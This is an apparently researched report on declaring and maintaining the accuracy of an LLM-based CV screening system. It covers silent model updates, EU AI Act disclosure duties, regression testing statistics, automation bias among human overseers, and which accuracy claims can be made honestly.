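A moving name, or alias, points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. A pinned version has a name that should always refer to the same model. The model behind an alias can change many times. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and its release notes recorded ten releases under that name over nineteen months.

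Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned names, five explain in their product documentation how to pin one, and two publish a central list showing which version each moving name currently points to. Pinned names often include a date, but Anthropic's have not included one since the Claude 4.6 generation, so developers have to check the documentation to see whether a name is pinned.

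Pinning fixes the model but not everything around it.

| | Moving name | Pinned version on a supplier's servers | Downloaded model on the company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Can change | Should stay the same | Stays the same |
| Serving software and number format | Can change | Can change | The company decides |
| Safety filters and routing | Can change | Can change | The company decides |
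| Availability | Continues with newer versions | Ends when the supplier retires the version | As long as the company wants |

The word "should" in the table matters because customers cannot check which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall found no company among the nine that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one the company evaluated. The model name returned with each answer is only the supplier's own label. Better proof is feasible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available.

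### Measured changes in commercial models

In the best-known early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they also asked the same version the same questions again, and the answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Any comparison of versions has to allow for this variation. The study is weak evidence of secret updates because the versions were openly different, but it shows how much a model's behaviour can change with an upgrade.

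A supplier can update a model without changing the name used to access it. The same 2026 paper describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under such a name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A pinned version may have changed too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Eight identical zeros could come from a silent update, which the paper calls the only plausible explanation, but they could also come from a fault in the experiment's own software.

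Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host). Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Because these probabilities vary slightly between requests, the researchers compared the averages of successive groups of 24 responses. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint.

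They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 a year at the host Fireworks and zero at OpenAI, where they followed 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. Zero changes in that time is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year by the rule of three, or more if changes tend to affect several endpoints at once. They saw no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 when they monitored it in the second half of 2025, but that was before the experiment with the eight zeros.

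Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models that anyone can download. Such a model stays fixed for a company that runs its own copy, but may change for one that rents it from a host. The researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not share details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

None of this shows that accuracy fell. A new type of processor could set off the same alarm as a new model, and Chauvin and colleagues could not tell the two apart.

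Hosts of the same model can also differ. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's service does not. Together AI discloses that it runs the downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format, while Groq does not disclose its format. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, Amazon's Bedrock service still listed it for another 143 days. Abraham and Bucknall documented these differences but did not measure their effect on accuracy, so the screening company should treat a change of host as a new version and test it.

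### What the supplier must tell the company

The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires a company that supplies a general-purpose model to give downstream providers information that enables them "to have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to comply with their own obligations. This duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum content. This includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats and sizes, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not mention accuracy, run-to-run variation or prompt sensitivity. The supplier's own evaluation results go in a separate file, which the supplier shows to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request.

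The screening company could argue that it is entitled to more than the minimum, because it can hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing how much the model's answers vary. The supplier could reply that the company can measure the variation itself. The article does not settle the point.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which suppliers can voluntarily use to show compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form covers matters such as intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements, and that it limits what downstream providers receive, largely as the Act's annexes do. The paper's description of the form does not mention run-to-run variation or prompt sensitivity.

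Article 25(4) is more promising. The European Commission's *Article 25* text, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an "AI model" used in it to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The agreement need not mention variation, but the screening company could ask for advance notice of changes, a minimum period before the model is retired and the results of repeated runs. A small company may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The AI Office can publish voluntary model contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet done so.

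The agreement should also secure the right to test the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through clauses on competing products that could also cover benchmarking. They propose a legal exemption for public-interest testing, but the exemption might require non-commercial intent, which would exclude the screening company.

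The same article now entitles a company that becomes the provider of somebody else's AI system to information about that system's "known limitations and failure modes" and to access for testing. A company can become the provider by, for example, turning a general chatbot into a recruitment tool. The entitlement does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The screening company built its own system on a model rather than taking over an existing system, so it probably has to rely on its written agreement.

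Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from the Article 53 documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that downloads such a model may therefore be entitled to less information, but it can keep the model unchanged for as long as it likes.

### A gap analysis made with a bank

Punzi and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They considered a recruitment system much like the invented one, in which another company's model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores applicants and helps draw up a shortlist. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions to help a provider collect evidence for them.

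Several of the questions go beyond the Act's wording. The Article 15 questions ask what accuracy threshold the provider chose and why, and which contractual safeguards keep accuracy appropriate if the system uses another company's model. The Article 13 questions ask whether the instructions for use name the upstream supplier, which the Act does not expressly require, and whether they tell deployers what to do if accuracy drops. Another question asks how recruiters learn that the difference between two applicants' scores is not statistically significant.

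The questions on Annex IV come closest to addressing variation. They cover which temperature and other sampling settings the provider chose, how it tracks model versions, and how it prevents changes at the supplier from producing inconsistent results. If the provider tolerates some inconsistency, it must explain how it decided the amount was negligible. The screening company could answer with its disagreement rate of 7.2%, but the questions do not indicate whether that rate would be acceptable.

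A downstream provider cannot insist on receiving a detailed specification of the model, its training methods or the reasons for key design choices. Punzi and colleagues argue that the provider needs these details to comply, but only the authorities are entitled to them. They base this on the Act and the Code, not on a survey of what suppliers disclose when asked. They have not yet tested the questions on a working system.

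For declared accuracy, the missing details may matter less than the paper suggests. The screening company can find out how often its system wrongly rejects nurses by testing the whole system, without seeing inside the model. It could not work out that rate from a description of the training methods. A supplier's promise to announce changes would be more useful, because the company would then know when to test again.

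### Repeating the test

The usual tool is a regression test, in which the company keeps a fixed set of cases and runs them again on a schedule and after every known change. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing two versions:

D = the share of cases in which the old and new versions give different outcomes

For a language model, some of these differences are due to chance. Two runs of the unchanged screening system disagree on about 36 of the 500 applications, and on between 28 and 44 about 95% of the time.

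Suppose the company counts 60 and finds that 12 applications went from always right to always wrong, while another 12 went from always wrong to always right. Average accuracy is still 89%, but 24 applicants would reliably get the opposite answer. *RADE* points out that a difference is not in itself a failure, because an update may improve some outcomes. The statistic also does not capture changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, such as a worse explanation for the same "no".

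The company also needs some new applications, or it will gradually fit its prompt to the same 500 cases as it adjusts to each update.

#### How large a fall justifies a new declaration

If the company tested weekly and investigated every difference above 2.4 points, the limit for two single runs with the same wording, it would get two or three false alarms a year.

Averaging several runs works better. Suppose the original 89% is the average of ten runs and the company repeats the test five times each month. The standard error of the difference is:

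√(0.036 / 5,000 + 0.036 / 2,500) = 0.46 points

The company could investigate whenever the monthly average falls by more than three times this amount (1.4 points), to below 87.6%. Chance alone would cause such a fall in about one test in 740. The rule would detect a true fall of two points about 90% of the time, but a fall of one point only about 20% of the time.

A fall to 87% on the same 500 applications is almost certainly real, even though it lies within the ±2.2-point confidence interval around the original figure. Most of that interval comes from the choice of applications, which is the same in both tests. The size of the fall on future applications is less certain. If the fall came from ten applications that changed from always right to always wrong, the estimated fall on similar applications would be 2 points, plus or minus 1.2.

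The company must also decide how large a fall in accuracy matters, which it cannot determine from statistics. With enough runs, it could detect a fall of a third of a point that no employer would care about. Overall accuracy could also stay the same while wrong rejections rose from 5% to 8% of qualified applicants, if wrong passes fell by the same number. The company therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of error. Abraham and Bucknall suggest several triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation, including a measured shift in behaviour and any change to a component such as a filter, but describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative.

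#### When to test, and what to record

A monthly test can leave a problem unnoticed for weeks. If the company's customers submit 2,000 applications a week and accuracy falls by two percentage points just after a test, the system will make about 160 extra errors in the next four weeks. The hourly check that Chauvin and colleagues used could give an earlier warning, and the company would run its full test after an alarm. They put the check's cost at 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for asking 100 exam questions every hour. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned the probabilities that the check requires.

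*Test Before You Deploy* recommends a gate, an automatic check that blocks an update until it meets set standards. If the supplier offers pinned versions, which stay fixed, the company can run the old and new versions side by side before it switches. If the company instead uses a model name that the supplier points to each new version, an update reaches recruiters before the company can test it.

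Each declared figure also needs a record of the test that produced it. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes release reviews at the bank BNP Paribas, where staff wrote documentation after the tests. As engineers repeated or updated the runs, it could become unclear which run a documented result came from. When one reviewer asked which tests had produced a score of 0.50, someone had to search a 209-line log. The paper's software attaches the identity of the run to every exported result. The screening company should likewise keep the model's exact name, the host, the prompt, the dates and every individual answer for its 89% figure.

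### Monitoring after sale

The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. Providers must include the monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment systems.

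Monitoring complements the regression test. If the score on the 500 applications stays steady but recruiters start to overrule the system more often, the cause is more likely a change in the applicants, the requirements or the recruiters than in the model. As in a pilot, a recruiter has to read a sample of the rejected applications, or most of the wrong rejections will be missing from the monitoring data.

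### Planned changes and substantial modifications

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, not just a new declaration, after a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this as either a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change of intended purpose.

A new upstream model could well meet that description. Punzi and colleagues give a new version of the underlying model as an example of a possibly substantial change. They also suggest that a change may not be substantial if accuracy and fairness stay within the limits approved at the first assessment. The regression test would then provide much of the evidence, but a provider would take a risk by relying on the test alone, because the recital covers changes that only "may" affect compliance.

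Article 13(3)(c) lets the provider tell employers in advance about changes it has already planned. The screening company could state in the instructions for use that it will adopt the supplier's next version only if average accuracy on the regression test is at least 88% and the system wrongly rejects no more than 5% of qualified applicants. It can set these conditions before the next version exists and its accuracy is known.

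A company that announces a model upgrade in advance might still need a new assessment. Article 43 makes an exception for changes determined in advance, but its wording refers to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. The recital explains this as automatically adapting how the system works, a description that hardly fits replacing one finished model with another.

The position is even less clear when the supplier changes the model without telling the company. The recital applies whenever "a change occurs", without specifying who must make it. CERRE's policy report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) notes that third parties in the supply chain may also modify a system, and urges companies to work out in advance which modifications would create new obligations.

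### What testing from outside cannot reach

Regular testing makes up for much of the company's inability to inspect the model, but it does not show why the system got an application wrong. The company may therefore struggle to predict which other applications the system will get wrong. If the supplier knows that the model handles Hungarian documents poorly, but none of the 500 test applications contains one, the company will not discover the problem by repeating its test.

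Testing also does not cover the periods between tests, and a version cannot be tested once it is gone. Suppose the system rejects an applicant in March, the supplier retires the model in June, and she asks for an explanation in October. Nobody can run her application through the same model again, so the company can rely only on what it or the employer recorded in March.

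## How overseers understand and use accuracy information

Recruiters may be no better at catching mistakes even if the screening company measures its system's accuracy, repeats the test after every update and gives employers the results. Article 14(4) expects an overseer to understand how well the system generally works and to notice when a particular answer may be wrong. An average helps only with the first. Suppose a recruiter reads that the system is right 89% of the time and concludes that about 55 of 500 answers will be wrong. If she overruled 55 answers at random, she would correct about six errors but make about 49 right answers wrong, and accuracy would fall to about 80%.

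Experiments on this subject measure different things that are easy to confuse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. Reliance is appropriate if people follow right answers and reject wrong ones. A warning could lower a recruiter's trust without changing her decisions, or it could make her overrule more answers, both right and wrong. Applicants benefit only if her final decisions improve.

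### What a stated accuracy does

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some received no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. Although the model's predictions were the same for everyone, participants who read 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than those who read 60%, 70% or nothing.

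Halfway through, the researchers told participants how often they and the model had been right so far. The model's figure was always 80%. The originally stated accuracy still had an effect afterwards, but it explained 1.4% of the variation in how often participants switched, down from 6.1%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, some participants learned halfway that the model had been right only 55% of the time. After that, whether they had originally read 60% or 90% made no detectable difference.

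Recruiters rarely get this kind of feedback, because an employer seldom finds out whether a rejected applicant was qualified. The declared accuracy may therefore influence them for longer than it did the participants. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also studied several performance figures together. According to a summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of answers more than the model's stated confidence did. To give recruiters such feedback, an employer could have someone check a sample of answers each month and show them the results.

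Telling people a model's accuracy can increase their trust in it, even when the accuracy is poor. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people who were trying to spot deceptive texts trusted a model more if they read that it was 50% accurate than if they read nothing about its accuracy. However, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) reports that guidelines combined with an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust.

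There is much less evidence that stating accuracy improves decisions. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that nobody had shown conclusively whether, or for whom, information about a model's performance was useful. In a later experiment, described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants didn't use an AI's advice well even though they knew it had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate as before, they could have scored far higher by always agreeing with it.

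### Percentages, counts and ranges

A figure can't help recruiters if they misunderstand it, so its format matters. In the first run of the screening test, 22% of the applicants the system rejected were qualified. The company could instead report that 80% of all applicants were qualified, and that the system accepted 95% of the qualified ones and rejected 70% of the others, but few readers would work out the 22% from these three percentages.

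Natural frequencies, which are counts that all start from one group of people, make it easier to work out how often a system's rejections are wrong. In a group of 100 applicants, for example, 80 might be qualified and 20 not. If the system rejects 4 of the qualified applicants and 14 of the unqualified ones, 4 of its 18 rejections are wrong. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reports that participants given problems with this structure reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and in 46% when they used natural frequencies. The counts in the example apply only to groups with a similar mix of applicants.

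In the experiment on deceptive texts, explaining the accuracy figure as a frequency lowered trust. With that explanation, a claim of 50% accuracy had almost the same effect as no claim. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that comparing accuracy with something familiar made the figure easier to understand, but did not necessarily improve reliance or the joint performance of people and system. There is therefore good evidence that clearer formats improve comprehension, but weak evidence that they improve decisions.

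Providers may worry that a range will look less credible than a single number. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that adding a numerical range to a statistic reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the number could be higher or lower reduced it more. The examples were facts such as unemployment figures, so the result may not fully apply to a product that someone is selling. A range also helps the screening company's customers, because an employer who expects an accuracy between 84% and 94% won't treat a result of 86% as a malfunction.

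Expressing doubt about every answer is less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the advice, but didn't make them more accurate or help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Why wrong answers look right

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher estimate than a random wrong one. It was 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations, only slightly better than guessing, and 0.75 to 0.78 for the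 models' own internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A recruiter who knows nursing qualifications might do better with the same warning.

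*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from a fictitious chatbot that was right half the time. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched the chatbot's.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
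| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. (Agreement with wrong answers was so high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.)

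Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. Participants agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was wrong but consistent. In the screening system, the two-sentence explanation beside each yes or no could therefore mislead the recruiter if it is fluent but wrong. A link to the line of the CV that mentions the licence would let the recruiter check the answer.

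### Signals shown with each application

The software could also help recruiters decide which answers to check more closely by marking applications on which repeated runs disagree, displaying the model's confidence, or flagging unusual inputs. The company's test results show which errors some of these signals would catch. Suppose the recruiter sees the answers from the first run, and 55 of the 500 are wrong, as in a typical run.

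| Applications the recruiter checks | Number | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 120 | 13 | 42 |
| Those on which two runs disagree | 36 | 18 | 37 |
| Those on which five runs are not unanimous | 68 | 29 | 26 |
| Those with foreign qualifications | 120 | 36 | 19 |

#### Agreement across runs

Disagreement between two runs is an efficient signal here, since half of the applications it flags have a wrong answer. But even unlimited runs would not reveal the 25 errors that the system makes every time. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-4.1 predicted how learners would do on the steps of a problem. Its predictions correlated at about 0.77 between runs (1 is perfect agreement), but at between 0.03 and 0.10 with the learners' actual results.

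People can easily take agreement between AI outputs as proof that they are correct. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. Of the 19 participants who knew the right answer beforehand and then saw only wrong passages, 18 changed their answer to Germany.

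When the passages conflicted, participants thought the AI was less capable, and more participants kept their original answer. Those who saw two conflicting passages also did better on questions about the content, but those who saw three did not. This benefit appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for factors such as how many passages were correct. The study used a single question, so it offers modest support for showing a recruiter both answers when two runs conflict. It offers stronger evidence against labelling unanimous answers "confirmed".

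#### The model's confidence

A model's confidence can come from the probabilities it assigns to its answers or from a number it writes when asked. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which the written number was less accurate. In their own tests of three models, the probabilities contained useful information, but those models are now old, and the probabilities can be misleading for newer models that reason before they answer. The screening company should therefore check whether confidence matches accuracy on its own applications. If the system reports 95% confidence for 200 answers, about 190 of them should be right.

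A signal that predicts errors may still not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as intended. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

The way an interface displays confidence also affects how people use a model's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a model's answers. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or check links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

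#### Unusual inputs

A flag for foreign qualifications would catch more of the screening system's errors than five repeated runs, though the recruiter would have to read 120 applications instead of 68. It could also catch errors that repeat in every run. But the flag works only because the company tested enough of these applications to know that the system is right on just 70% of them. If an application is unlike anything in the test, software may be able to flag it as unusual, but the company has no results showing how often the system gets such applications wrong. Published evidence on how well these flags predict errors in current language models is scarce. Flagging everyone who trained abroad might also make those applicants wait longer for an answer.

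The recruiter needs help judging the applications that the software flags. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims that a model was unsure about. When they saw only the evidence the model had gathered, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the claims the model had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others. Other kinds of help, such as showing the model's verdict, raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. For flagged applications, the company could therefore hide the software's yes or no and highlight the relevant lines of the CV.

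Showing overseers alternative answers is less promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. The screening system has only two possible answers, so this method would always show both.

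### Automation bias among professionals

Researchers first described automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine's recommendations, in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

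Training did not prevent doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's ordinary advice on six written cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

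*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to CV screening. In 1,526 scenarios, 528 people had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Previous hiring experience made no difference. Participants' opinion of the recommendations affected their choices, but under some conditions even those who thought the recommendations poor were influenced.

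The candidates in this experiment were about equally qualified, so no single recommendation looked wrong. The bias was visible only across many decisions. A recruiter can't detect such bias by examining each application more carefully, so the employer needs results for each group of applicants.

Professionals sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes child-welfare workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A glitch caused the tool to display some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's text into their notes, though this does not show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

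*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests an explanation for the mixed results. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker or absent where experts did work that matched their real jobs. The mammogram study is a clear exception, so an employer can't assume that expertise will protect its recruiters from automation bias.

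Better systems may even make overseers less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites evidence of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", with experienced recruiters benefiting from a lower-quality AI but doing worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Declaring a high accuracy could plausibly make overseers less attentive too.

Relying too little on a system also makes results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to test-based recommendations had worse results from their hires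 on average. An employer should therefore not judge its recruiters by how often they overrule the system.

### If nobody reads the instructions

One objection is that the people who oversee a system seldom read its instructions. This is plausible, although there seems to be no published study of how often recruiters do. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, although the links were right below the answer. Recruiters may also be unable to act on what they read. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* treats human review as weak evidence of protection unless the reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

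The usual reply is that instructions can work even if not every recruiter reads them, because employers use them to plan training, set up the software and decide how many applications each person handles. The evidence differs for each of these three uses.

The evidence on training is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after AI training or in a workflow designed for collaboration. Wilson and colleagues found that taking a test of unconscious associations before screening could raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes by 13%. But the doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of instruction.

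The evidence is strongest for the interface, since randomised experiments have repeatedly shown that changing what it displays affects how people act. But a plausible design can backfire, as when showing scores for each reasoning step led people to check less. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend testing such features with users before release.

If a recruiter needs four minutes to read an application properly, reading all 500 takes about 33 hours. Reading only the 90 that received a "no" in the first run takes six hours, and reading the 36 on which two runs disagree takes less than two and a half. An employer that allows its recruiters one hour has in effect decided that they will accept most of the answers without properly reading the applications, whatever the instructions recommend.

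The screening company could measure how many of the system's errors its recruiters correct by giving them past applications with known answers, including some that the system got wrong, and comparing their decisions with and without the system's output. It should also count the right answers they wrongly overrule. Suppose recruiters who read all 500 applications corrected 40% of the 55 wrong answers and wrongly overruled 2% of the right ones. Accuracy would rise from 89% to about 91.6%. If they wrongly overruled 5% of the right answers, they would introduce about as many errors as they removed.

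## What instructions for use can honestly claim

Employers plan training and workloads around the instructions for use, so the provider needs evidence for every statement in them. A measurement describes what happened in a test, such as "The system judged 450 of 500 past applications correctly in its first run." A forecast holds only under the stated conditions, such as "On applications like those in the test, expect an average accuracy between 87% and 91%." A guarantee allows no exceptions, such as "Accuracy will never fall below 85%."

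The accuracy clause in the European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the provider to give a measurement, the level "against which" it tested the system, and a forecast, the level "which can be expected". The provider must also describe the circumstances on which the forecast depends. The clause doesn't require a guarantee, and the screening company couldn't give one, because an employer's applicants might all resemble the 25 that the system always gets wrong.

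Some products carry a guaranteed accuracy. The European Commission's *Recital 74* refers to EU law on measuring instruments, which, for example, limits the error of a shop's scales. Scales measure one quantity, and an inspector can check them against known weights. No equivalent set of standard job applications exists, and the recital only provides for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for AI.

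The screening company can still guarantee what ordinary software controls, for example that the product won't send a rejection until a recruiter has confirmed it. It could also promise a refund if accuracy on an agreed sample falls below 85%, which would settle who pays for a poor result but wouldn't make one less likely.

### Six common claims

#### "89% accurate"

The company can truthfully report 89% as the screening system's measured average over repeated runs. It must also state the metric (here, the share of all answers that are right), the test cases, the version, the date and the number of runs. It should decide before testing which result it will report, because selecting the best score afterwards would raise the figure. The best of five runs would typically be about 90%, and the best of the 20 recruiters' wordings would give 91%.

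Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, found this kind of selection in model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. They looked at 300 fine-tuned language models (models trained further for a particular task). Two of the cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three training runs but gave results only for that run.

A recruiter may also take 89% as the chance that any given answer is right, although it is only 60% for the borderline applications.

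#### "At least 85% accurate"

An average score can't support a claim about minimum performance. Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model to detect false statements in AI-written answers, changing only the random seed. Most of the detectors scored about 97%, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than chance. The average lay between the two groups, at a score almost none of the detectors had.

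They therefore propose that developers count failures. The developer states the required score, the failure rate it will tolerate and who set both. It then reports how many runs it made and how many fell short, and calculates an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that limit is above the tolerated rate, the claim counts as "not established".

The screening company can count employers' wordings in the same way that Choi and colleagues counted training runs. Two of the 20 recruiters' wordings scored below 85%, so with 95% confidence the true share could be as high as 28%. To claim that no more than 5% of employers will fall below 85%, the company would need to test 59 wordings without a failure, or 93 with only one.

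The company also has to say what the 85% applies to, because the table assumes that employers follow the company's advice to list one requirement per line.

| What "at least 85%" might describe | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy across employers, on applications like those in the test | Yes, since the interval is 87% to 91% |
| One new employer's long-run accuracy | Not for all: about one employer in 25 would fall short, if the effects of wording follow a bell curve |
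| One employer's first 100 applications | No: roughly one employer in seven would see a lower score |
| An employer with 60% foreign-trained applicants | No: its expected accuracy is 80% |

#### "Deterministic"

This claim is false for the screening system, because two runs give different results for about 36 of the 500 applications. A provider that used batch-invariant software could support the claim for one version on one type of hardware, though the design of a language-model product rarely justifies a guarantee.

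Unless a system is designed to always give the same answer to the same input, its provider has only test results to rely on. If the provider ran 500 applications twice and no answer changed, the rule of three would put the rate of changed answers below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. An employer that ran 5,000 applications twice could still see up to about 30 answers change. The provider should therefore write "No answer changed when we ran 500 applications twice" instead of "deterministic".

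#### "Robust to rephrasing"

This claim doesn't specify what stays the same or who did the rephrasing. The company can truthfully write: "When 20 recruiters rewrote the job requirements, accuracy ranged from 78% to 91%. The lowest score came from requirements written as one long sentence." An employer can respond by formatting its requirements differently.

That range covers only average accuracy. To claim that individual answers are stable, the company would also have to compare the wordings on each application and repeat the comparison when the upstream model changes.

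#### "Suitable for all applicants"

No test includes every kind of applicant, and the margins of error for small groups are wide. If 40 of the foreign-trained applicants came from distant countries and the system judged half of them correctly, its measured accuracy for that group would be 50% ± 15 points. If the system is as accurate for a group as it is on average, measuring that accuracy to within 5 points takes about 150 applications from the group, so ten separate groups would need about 1,500.

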